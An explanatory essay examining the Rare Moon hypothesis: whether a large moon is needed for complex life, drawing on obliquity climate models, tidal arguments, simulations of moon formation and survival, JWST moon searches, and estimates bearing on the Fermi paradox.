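These figures assume the orbital motions of our solar system. In some of the hypothetical systems studied by Armstrong and colleagues, giant planets on steeply inclined orbits drive an Earth-like planet's tilt between about 10° and 60° in cycles of less than 16,000 years. The tilt then changes by about a degree every 160 years, and the polar circles move about 700 metres a year, which is too fast for many trees to keep up with. The neighbouring planets cause these rapid changes, and the lack of a moon alone would not produce them.

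Climate can also change much faster than the sunlight that drives it. Ice reflects sunlight, so a growing ice sheet cools its surroundings and makes more ice. This effect, called ice–albedo feedback, is how tilt changes of about a degree can help bring on ice ages, and it is the best argument that a changing tilt is worse than a constant one. If the feedback goes far enough, ice spreads to the equator and the planet becomes a "snowball".

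### Do swings cause freezing or prevent it?

Armstrong and colleagues found that swings in tilt can keep a planet from freezing. They modeled 17 hypothetical planetary systems, each with a Sun-like star, an Earth-mass planet at Earth's distance and one or two larger planets. They computed the Earth-like planet's orbit and tilt over about a million years, then used a simple climate model to find how far from its star the planet could be before it froze. To separate the effect of change from the effect of a high tilt, they ran each system again with the tilt and orbital shape fixed at their averages.

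The outer edge of the habitable zone was up to 93 percent further out than in a system like ours. Most of this came from high average tilts and elongated orbits, but the changes themselves added up to 20 percent and never moved the edge inwards. Rapid swings in tilt kept exposing each ice cap to strong summer sunlight before the ice could spread. Armstrong and his colleagues inferred that planets with large, rapid swings are more likely to be habitable than planets with negligible ones, "such as the Earth". On that view, a moon that steadies its planet's tilt can make the planet less habitable.

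In *Exo-Milankovitch Cycles II* (2018), Deitrick, Barnes and colleagues, including Armstrong, ran the same 17 systems through a better climate model and found the opposite of the earlier result. Wherever the swings made a difference, they moved the outer edge of the habitable zone inwards compared with a fixed tilt and orbit.

Two simplifications in the 2014 model explain the reversal. A planet's heat loss to space rises with its temperature $T$, roughly as $A + BT$, and a large $B$ stabilises the climate because a slight cooling sharply reduces the heat lost. Measurements of Earth give a $B$ of about 2.1 watts per square metre per degree, but the model implied 4.95. The model also let no heat flow between latitudes, so ice in one band couldn't chill the next, and the feedback that produces snowballs was almost absent.

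In the new model, small differences can decide whether a planet freezes over, as two nearly identical planets show. One planet's tilt peaked at about 30°, and its ice sheets grew to nearly 4 km thick and then melted. The other's peaked at about 35°, and the planet froze over completely after about 750,000 years. At 35°, the ice edge had no stable position between the pole and the equator, so a large ice cap had to either collapse or spread over the whole planet. It spread because the orbit was nearly circular at the time, which reduced the year's total sunlight.

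This is the best evidence that a *changing* tilt is dangerous, and a moonless Earth's tilt would certainly pass through 35° at times. But the shape of the simulated planets' orbits also varied far more than Earth's does, and Deitrick and colleagues found that these variations drove most of the growth and retreat of the ice. The planets also received slightly less sunlight than Earth. With another atmosphere, the dangerous tilt would be different or might not exist. Freezing would not necessarily be permanent either. Earth probably went through several snowball episodes before animals became widespread, and photosynthetic life survived them.

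The benefit of a *high* tilt on cold planets has held up. Colose, Del Genio and Way (2019), in *Enhanced Habitability on High Obliquity Bodies near the Outer Edge*, compared water-covered planets tilted at 20° and 75° in a three-dimensional model with ocean currents. Under Earth's sunlight and with 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the planet at 75° was about 7 °C warmer on average, and even its winter hemisphere was warmer than that of the planet at 20°. They then cut the sunlight to 70 percent of Earth's, equivalent to moving the planet about a fifth further from the Sun. Every planet at 20° froze completely, while every planet at 75° had at least some melting at the poles in summer. With 1 percent carbon dioxide, ice on the planet at 75° melted at some point in the year over about a quarter of the surface.

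Strong seasons also seem to protect a planet when they come from an elongated orbit instead of a tilt. *Snowball Bistability Vanishes at Moderate Orbital Eccentricity*, a three-dimensional study from 2025, found that on such orbits the same sunlight can no longer sustain either a frozen or an unfrozen state. The result was much the same with a tilt of 23° as with no tilt.

So a moon that holds its planet at 20° could be a drawback in the outer habitable zone, where a tilt of 75° might keep some water from freezing. However, *The habitable zone of Earth-like planets with different levels of atmospheric pressure* (2013) reports that habitability rises with tilt only up to about 60°, then falls as a permanent belt of ice builds up around the equator, and that tilt matters little at three times Earth's air pressure. *Climates of Gl 514 b* (2026), which models a planet of a nearby star, finds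 that a high tilt can't make the planet temperate with less than about 7.5 bars of carbon dioxide.

Williams and Kasting calculated that if Earth were 1.4 times as far from the Sun, it would build up 2.1 bars of carbon dioxide, enough to soften the seasons so that even a 90° tilt would be harmless over most of its surface. But a tenth of a bar of carbon dioxide is enough to knock a person unconscious within minutes. Many of the cold planets that tolerate any tilt may therefore suit microbes but not animals like Earth's, whether or not they have a moon.

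A wandering tilt can also do damage without ice–albedo feedback. *Obliquity Variations of Habitable Zone Planets Kepler-62f and Kepler-186f* (2017) gives the example of Mars, where large changes of tilt may have caused the atmosphere to collapse.

### A steady tilt can be a bad one

A large moon can stabilize a planet's tilt even at an angle that is bad for life. *Tidal obliquity evolution of potentially habitable planets* (2011) warns that a tilt below about 5° could seriously hinder habitability, because the poles get so little sunlight that the contrast with the equator becomes extreme. On some planets the atmosphere might freeze out at the poles.

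The danger is milder for a planet like Earth. Later climate models did not support the suggestion by Laskar and his colleagues that at zero tilt the polar caps would grow until the planet froze. In simulations by Adams and colleagues, a planet with an 8° tilt and a 29-hour day scored 48 percent, somewhat worse than Earth and ten points below the one tilted at 78°. If a moonless planet starts out nearly upright, some wandering of its tilt could improve its climate.

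### Two arguments from tides

Other writers have argued that life needs a large moon for its tides, but that is a separate claim and does not fix the problems with the argument about tilt.

The molecular biologist Richard Lathe argued in *Fast tidal cycling and the origin of life* (2004) that tides helped the first genetic molecules to copy themselves. The young Moon was much closer and Earth spun faster, so strong tides would have flooded and drained the shores every few hours. As a pool dried, its salts would become concentrated and molecular strands could pair up. The next tide would dilute the salt and separate the strands, leaving each free to act as a template for another. Laboratories copy DNA by a similar cycle, using heat instead of salt.

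Péter Varga and two colleagues replied in 2006 that Earth's day was already much longer at that time than Lathe had assumed, which would make the tides too slow for his scheme. Pools beside hot springs also fill and dry out without a moon. If Lathe were right, moonless planets would lack even microbes, whereas the Rare Moon hypothesis is that life on them doesn't develop beyond microbes.

In *Dynamical, biological and anthropic consequences of equal lunar and solar angular radii* (2014), the astrophysicist Steven Balbus proposed that tides helped limbs to evolve. A body's tidal pull is proportional to its density times the cube of its apparent width. The Moon and Sun look almost equally wide, so their tides differ mainly by the ratio of their densities, and the Moon's are a little over twice as strong. Tides this similar in strength reinforce each other at new and full moon and partly cancel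 a week later. The highest tides leave pools far up the shore that the sea may not reach again for days or weeks. In his account, fish stranded in these pools survived if they could crawl back to water, which favored the evolution of limbs.

Fish can also be stranded without tides, since rivers and lakes shrink in dry seasons, and *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with limb-like fins, comes from stream deposits. Plants and the ancestors of insects had moved onto land millions of years before fish did. So even if Balbus is right about fish, he has explained how our ancestors came ashore but not why complex life on land should need a moon.

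## How rare are large moons, and how much of the silence could that explain?

The hypothesis also requires large moons to be rare. Astronomers have not yet confirmed a moon around any planet outside the solar system, so estimates of how common large moons are come from simulations of how they form and how long they last.

### A common sort of accident

Rocky planets probably finish growing through giant impacts, which are collisions between bodies ranging in size from the Moon to Mars. *The Role of Giant Impacts in Planet Formation* (Gabriel and Cambioni, 2023) reviews the evidence that one of these impacts formed our Moon. In the standard version, a body about as massive as Mars struck the young Earth off-centre, only slightly faster than if their gravity alone had pulled them together. It moved away, then fell back and merged with Earth. Some of the debris stayed in orbit and gathered into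 the Moon.

The giant-impact hypothesis explains why the Moon has a small iron core, since the debris was mostly rock, and why Moon rocks contain little of the elements that boil away easily. It is less successful at explaining why Earth and the Moon have nearly identical proportions of isotopes, the variants of an element that differ in mass, because in simulations most of the debris comes from the impactor. Some researchers therefore prefer a more violent collision that mixed the two bodies, or a series of collisions.

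Giant impacts should be routine wherever rocky planets form, although Laskar took the Moon's origin to be improbable. Most of these impacts are off-centre. Let $b$ measure how far off-centre a collision is, from 0 for head-on to 1 for barely touching. The chance of a value below $b$ is $b^2$, so about 48 percent of collisions fall between 0.4 and 0.8. Below that range little debris reaches orbit, and above it the impactor often escapes. The uncertain part is how often a suitable collision leaves a large moon that lasts.

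### Counting moons in simulated solar systems

Elser, Moore and colleagues (2011), in *How common are Earth-Moon planetary systems?*, took 64 existing simulations in which 2,000 small bodies around a Sun-like star merge into planets, with Jupiter and Saturn further out. The simulations produced about 180 rocky planets but no moons, because they treated every collision as a perfect merger. Elser and colleagues therefore estimated how much debris each collision would have put into orbit, using a formula fitted to detailed impact simulations:

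$$\frac{m_{\rm disc}}{m_{\rm tot}}\approx 2.8\left(\frac{0.1}{\gamma}\right)^{1.25}\left(\frac{m_{\rm pass}}{m_{\rm tot}}\right)^2.$$

Here $m_{\rm tot}$ is the combined mass of the two bodies, $\gamma$ is the impactor's share of it, and $m_{\rm pass}$ is the mass of the part of the impactor that misses the target. If the impactor has a tenth of the total mass and 60 percent of the impactor misses, about 1 percent of the total mass ends up in orbit. For an Earth-mass planet, that is four fifths of the Moon's mass.

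The researchers assumed that half of the debris becomes a moon, and they excluded moons that tides would soon have pulled down onto their planets. Almost one planet in two then had a moon that could steady its tilt, at least at first. Fifteen collisions gave a planet of at least half Earth's mass a moon of at least half our Moon's mass, which works out to one such pair for every 12 planets. Allowing for uncertainty about which collisions make moons and which moons survive later collisions, the researchers put the rate between 1 in 45 and 1 in 4.

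That range leaves out the uncertainty about the moons' masses. If moons gather debris very inefficiently, almost none of the 180 simulated planets has a moon that large, while in the best case about 60 do. The 180 also include small planets, so the rate among planets of at least half Earth's mass should be higher than 1 in 12. All 64 simulations include a Jupiter and a Saturn, which many planetary systems may lack.

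A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. Elser and colleagues cite simulations by Sean Raymond and others in which only 4 percent of late giant impacts had the speed and angle thought necessary to form our Moon. Raymond's group therefore called the Moon a cosmic rarity. But the Rare Moon hypothesis requires only a moon that steadies its planet's tilt, and a wider range of collisions can make one.

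Nakajima, Genda and colleagues (2022), in *Large planets may not form fractionally large moons*, found that a planet can be too massive to form a proportionally large moon. Collisions between larger bodies vaporise more of the debris. Growing moonlets orbit slightly faster than the vapour around them, and the resulting headwind slows them. In a disc made entirely of rock vapour, a moonlet 2 km across would fall into the planet in about a day, but the debris needs years or decades to gather into a moon. Much of such a disc is lost before it cools.

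In simulations by Nakajima and colleagues, the debris was about 35 percent vapour when an impact made a rocky planet of Earth's mass, and at least 97 percent vapour when it made one of 6 Earth masses (about 1.6 times Earth's radius). For icy planets the limit was about one Earth mass. These limits are approximate because the team tried only one impact angle and one relative speed. They exclude many of the larger rocky planets that astronomers have found, but barely change the estimate for planets like Earth.

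### How a planet loses its moon

A moon raises a tidal bulge on its planet. If the planet spins faster than the moon orbits, its rotation carries the bulge ahead of the moon. The bulge pulls the moon forward into a wider orbit, and the moon's pull on the bulge slows the planet's spin. If the planet spins more slowly than the moon orbits, the bulge lags behind and the moon spirals inwards until it reaches the Roche limit, where the planet's gravity tears it apart.

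The boundary between these two fates is the synchronous distance, at which one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the planet. This distance grows as the planet slows, so a moon that starts beyond it must retreat fast enough to stay beyond it. A moon retreats at a rate proportional to its mass, but it slows the planet at a rate proportional to the square of its mass. The synchronous distance can therefore overtake a very heavy moon, which then spirals inwards and is destroyed.

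*Tidal Demise* (Kane, Selsis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Venus, which has no moon and takes 243 days to rotate. The study simulated 4.5 billion years for moons of various masses that started five Venus radii from the planet's centre. With moderate tidal friction, a moon like ours survived if Venus's initial day was 12 hours or shorter. With an initial day of 15 hours, Venus destroyed the moon after about a billion years. With one longer than 16 hours, the moon started inside the synchronous distance and was gone within a million years. A moon twice as heavy as ours lasted only 33 million years with a 12-hour initial day, but it survived in a second model, in which friction weakens as Venus's rotation period approaches the moon's orbital period.

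Venus may never have had a moon. In *The possibility of a giant impact on Venus*, Bussmann, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) estimated that a giant impact fits the planet's present rotation if Venus took at least two Earth days to rotate afterwards. According to Kane and colleagues, debris from the impacts that best fit would probably have fallen back before a moon could form. Cowing (2026) carries the university's press release on their work under the headline *Venus (Probably) Ate Its Moon*, which therefore goes too far. In the release, Kane also says that a moon has benefits but "isn't required for habitability".

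For planets at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, this kind of loss probably doesn't much reduce Elser and colleagues' estimate. Most of the moon-forming collisions in their simulations left the planet with a day of 2 to 5 hours. Even if the true spins were 30 percent slower, most of the moons would start outside the synchronous distance and move away.

### Red dwarfs

Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, are the most common kind, and their habitable zones are so close in that moons have little room. A planet can hold a moon only within part of its Hill sphere, the region where its gravity outweighs the star's. The sphere's radius is

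$$r_H=a_p\left(\frac{m_p}{3m_\star}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $a_p$ is the planet's distance from the star and $m_p$ and $m_\star$ are the masses of planet and star. Moons that orbit in the same direction as the planet spins are safe out to roughly 0.4 Hill radii. For Earth that is about 95 Earth radii, and the Moon orbits at 60. For an Earth-mass planet in the middle of the habitable zone of a star with 0.23 of the Sun's mass, it is only about 20.

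Patel, Quarles and colleagues (2025), in *Tidally Torn*, simulated moons with our Moon's mass around such planets, giving each planet a 5-hour day and Earth's present tidal friction. All or nearly all of the moons drifted out of the safe region:

| Star's mass (Sun = 1) | Habitable zone (Earth–Sun distance = 1) | How long the moon lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.08–0.18 | less than 10 million years |
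| 0.44 | 0.17–0.35 | about 1–50 million years |
| 0.57 | 0.27–0.52 | usually much less than a billion years, at most about 1.35 billion |

Moons would last longer if friction were weaker. In a simpler calculation that left out the star's periodic tugs on the moon, moons around the middle star lasted up to 1–2 billion years with a seventh of Earth's friction, which might be realistic for a dry planet.

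Patel and colleagues treated the moon as a point, which leaves out tides inside the moon. Kisare and Fabrycky (2023), in *Tidal Dissipation in Satellites Prevents Hill Sphere Escape*, included them in 5,820 simulations of a close-in Earth-like planet with a moon like ours. When friction in the moon was at least half as strong as in the planet, the moon usually stopped retreating at about 0.41 Hill radii. The planet's spin kept slowing, but the angular momentum it lost then went into the planet's orbit around the star. Patel and colleagues stopped their simulations when the moon passed about 0.4 Hill radii, so they would have counted a moon that stopped at 0.41 as lost.

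The two results are hard to compare because Kisare and Fabrycky used a star of the Sun's mass and left out the tides that the star raises on the planet. They expected the parked moons to last for hundreds of millions of years and then spiral inwards once the planet's spin had slowed. That may be too little time for animals to evolve, since they took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth.

A parked moon would also do little to steady its planet's tilt. At a distance of $x$ Hill radii, the ratio of the moon's torque on the planet's bulge to the star's is

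$$\frac{m_M/a_M^3}{m_\star/a_p^3}=\frac{3}{x^3}\,\frac{m_M}{m_p},$$

where $m_M$ and $a_M$ are the moon's mass and distance. For our Moon, at 0.26 Hill radii, the ratio is a little over 2. At 0.41 the same moon has only about half the star's torque, whatever the mass of the star.

But it isn't clear that these planets need moons. Planets of red dwarfs orbit so close to their star that its tides affect their tilt. *The Coupled Tidal Evolution of the Moons and Spins of Warm Exoplanets* reports that these tides generally bring the tilt to zero or hold it at one of a few stable values. Such planets may be unsuitable for animals for other reasons, including the flares of young red dwarfs, but a hypothesis about wandering tilts gives no obvious reason to rule them out.

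### Looking for a moon like ours

In *The JWST Search for Earth-Luna Analogs*, Emily Pass and three colleagues looked for such a moon with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). They watched two roughly Earth-sized planets, TOI 700 d and e, each cross once in front of their star, a red dwarf with 0.42 times the Sun's radius. A moon would block a little extra light before, during or after its planet's crossing. A moon the size of ours would dim the Sun by 6 parts per million, but this smaller star by about 36.

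The star's brightness flickered by about 46 parts per million over periods of around 16 minutes, probably because of hot gas rising and sinking at its surface. This flicker is larger than the signal and lasts about as long as the changes a moon would cause. To test which moons they could detect, Pass and her colleagues added 16,000 simulated moons to the data for each planet. They could generally recover only moons larger than Ganymede, the largest moon in the solar system, on orbits longer than two days. For planet e, a model with a moon fitted very slightly better than one without, at odds of 1.15 to 1, which is no evidence of a moon.

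If astronomers can remove the flicker, the existing data would reveal any moon like ours around planet d. Patel and colleagues predict that there is none, because the system is more than 1.5 billion years old. Even clearly finding no moon would only show that moons are rare around red dwarfs. The rate around Sun-like stars would still be unknown.

Astronomers could also look for giant impacts directly. Tanna, Lock and colleagues (2026), in *Can giant impacts be directly detected in other star systems?*, calculated that a giant impact would make a planetary system brighten suddenly and then fade over days to years. They expect between 0 and 14 such events in the next data release from Gaia, a European space telescope that has repeatedly measured nearly 2 billion stars. Counting them would test how common giant impacts are, but not how many of them leave moons.

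Astronomers can count large moons only in the solar system, where one of the four rocky planets has one. But if observers need a large moon, Earth can't be counted, because observers would find one around their own planet however rare such moons were. The other three planets have none, which is only weak evidence that large moons are rare. Even if one rocky planet in four had a large moon, a sample of three would include none 42 percent of the time.

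### How many planets would be left?

If the Galaxy has ten billion otherwise suitable planets, a tenth of the highest estimate Webb cites, then more than 200 million of them have a large moon at the lowest rate Elser and colleagues give.

Leaving out red dwarfs reduces the number further. They make up about three quarters of the Galaxy's stars, and Patel and colleagues cite estimates that each has an average of 0.24 or 0.33 Earth-sized planets in its habitable zone. If we favour the hypothesis by assuming that nine in ten of the suitable planets orbit red dwarfs and that none of these can produce a civilisation, one billion planets remain.

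| Share of planets with a large moon | Number out of 10 billion | Number out of 1 billion, without red dwarfs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 2.5 billion | 250 million |
| 1 in 12 | 830 million | 83 million |
| 1 in 45 | 220 million | 22 million |
| 1 in a million (Webb's low guess) | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The rarity of large moons could explain the silence by itself only if every suitable planet with a large moon produced a civilisation and no more than about one planet in a billion had such a moon, or one in ten billion with red dwarfs included. The simulations don't suggest a rate anywhere near that low. Laskar's reduction of "several orders of magnitude" would also require large moons to be much rarer than 1 in 45.

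Other obstacles could explain the rest of the silence. If there were ten billion suitable planets, 1 in 45 had a large moon, and only one in a million of those with a large moon produced a civilisation that we could detect, there would be about 220 such civilisations. Large moons would have to be about 200 times rarer to reduce that number to one, and even then the other obstacles would account for most of the silence.

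All these figures assume that no civilisation arises without a large moon. If planets without a large moon were a tenth as likely to produce a civilisation as planets with one, a rate of 1 in 45 would reduce the number of civilisations by a factor of only about eight.

### Is our own Moon evidence?

If observers need a large moon, all of them have one, but if moons make no difference, the fraction of observers with one is just $f$, the fraction of planets with one. Finding that we have a large moon therefore multiplies the odds that moons are necessary by $1/f$, which is between 4 and 45 for the rates given by Elser and colleagues. If $f$ is 1 in 12, for example, prior odds of 1 to 20 rise to 12 to 20, a probability of about 38 percent.

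This calculation is fair only if someone chose a large moon as the feature to test before knowing that Earth had one. But people noticed that the Moon was unusual and then asked whether life needed it. Similar arguments exist for other features that Earth has and its neighbours lack, such as active plate tectonics and a strong magnetic field. Suppose there are 20 unusual features a planet can have, each found independently on one planet in 20. About 64 percent of planets then have at least one, even if life needs none of them. Finding some rare feature on Earth would therefore multiply the odds that life needs such a feature by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

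Unlike a feature of Earth picked at random, the Moon might matter for a physical reason, its effect on Earth's tilt. The case that a large moon is necessary therefore depends mostly on how much a wandering tilt harms life, and the climate models suggest that the harm is limited.

Waltham looked for a more specific sign of selection in *Anthropic Selection for the Moon's Mass* (2004). He found that Earth could have kept a stable tilt with a wide range of moons, and that ours is close to the upper limit. A heavier moon would have slowed Earth's spin more and moved away faster, so the wobble of Earth's axis would already have slowed into resonance. In *The Large-Moon Hypothesis: Can It Be Tested?* (2006), he asked how to test whether complex life needs a large moon.

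A need for a steady tilt doesn't explain why our Moon is so near the limit, since a smaller one would have been safer. Waltham's result suggests either chance or a different benefit of a heavy moon, such as milder ice ages, the explanation he later favoured. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with only one inhabited planet to examine.

In *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2023), Sandora, Airapetian and colleagues argue against the hypothesis using observer selection. They suppose that many universes exist with different physical constants, such as the strength of electromagnetism and the masses of particles, and ask where most observers would live under various assumptions about what life needs. For most values of the constants, planets have steady tilts without a moon. If life needs a steady tilt, nearly every planet in those universes qualifies, but only a small fraction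 do in ours. We should then expect to find ourselves in one of those universes, so they conclude that the need for a large moon is "untenable" in a multiverse.

Their conclusion depends on the existence of other universes and on an assumption about how often each set of constants occurs. But they also found that if life needs a steady tilt, we would be unlikely to orbit a star as large as the Sun, because planets of smaller stars have steady tilts without moons. This objection doesn't depend on other universes, but it is weaker if planets of smaller stars are unsuitable for life for other reasons.
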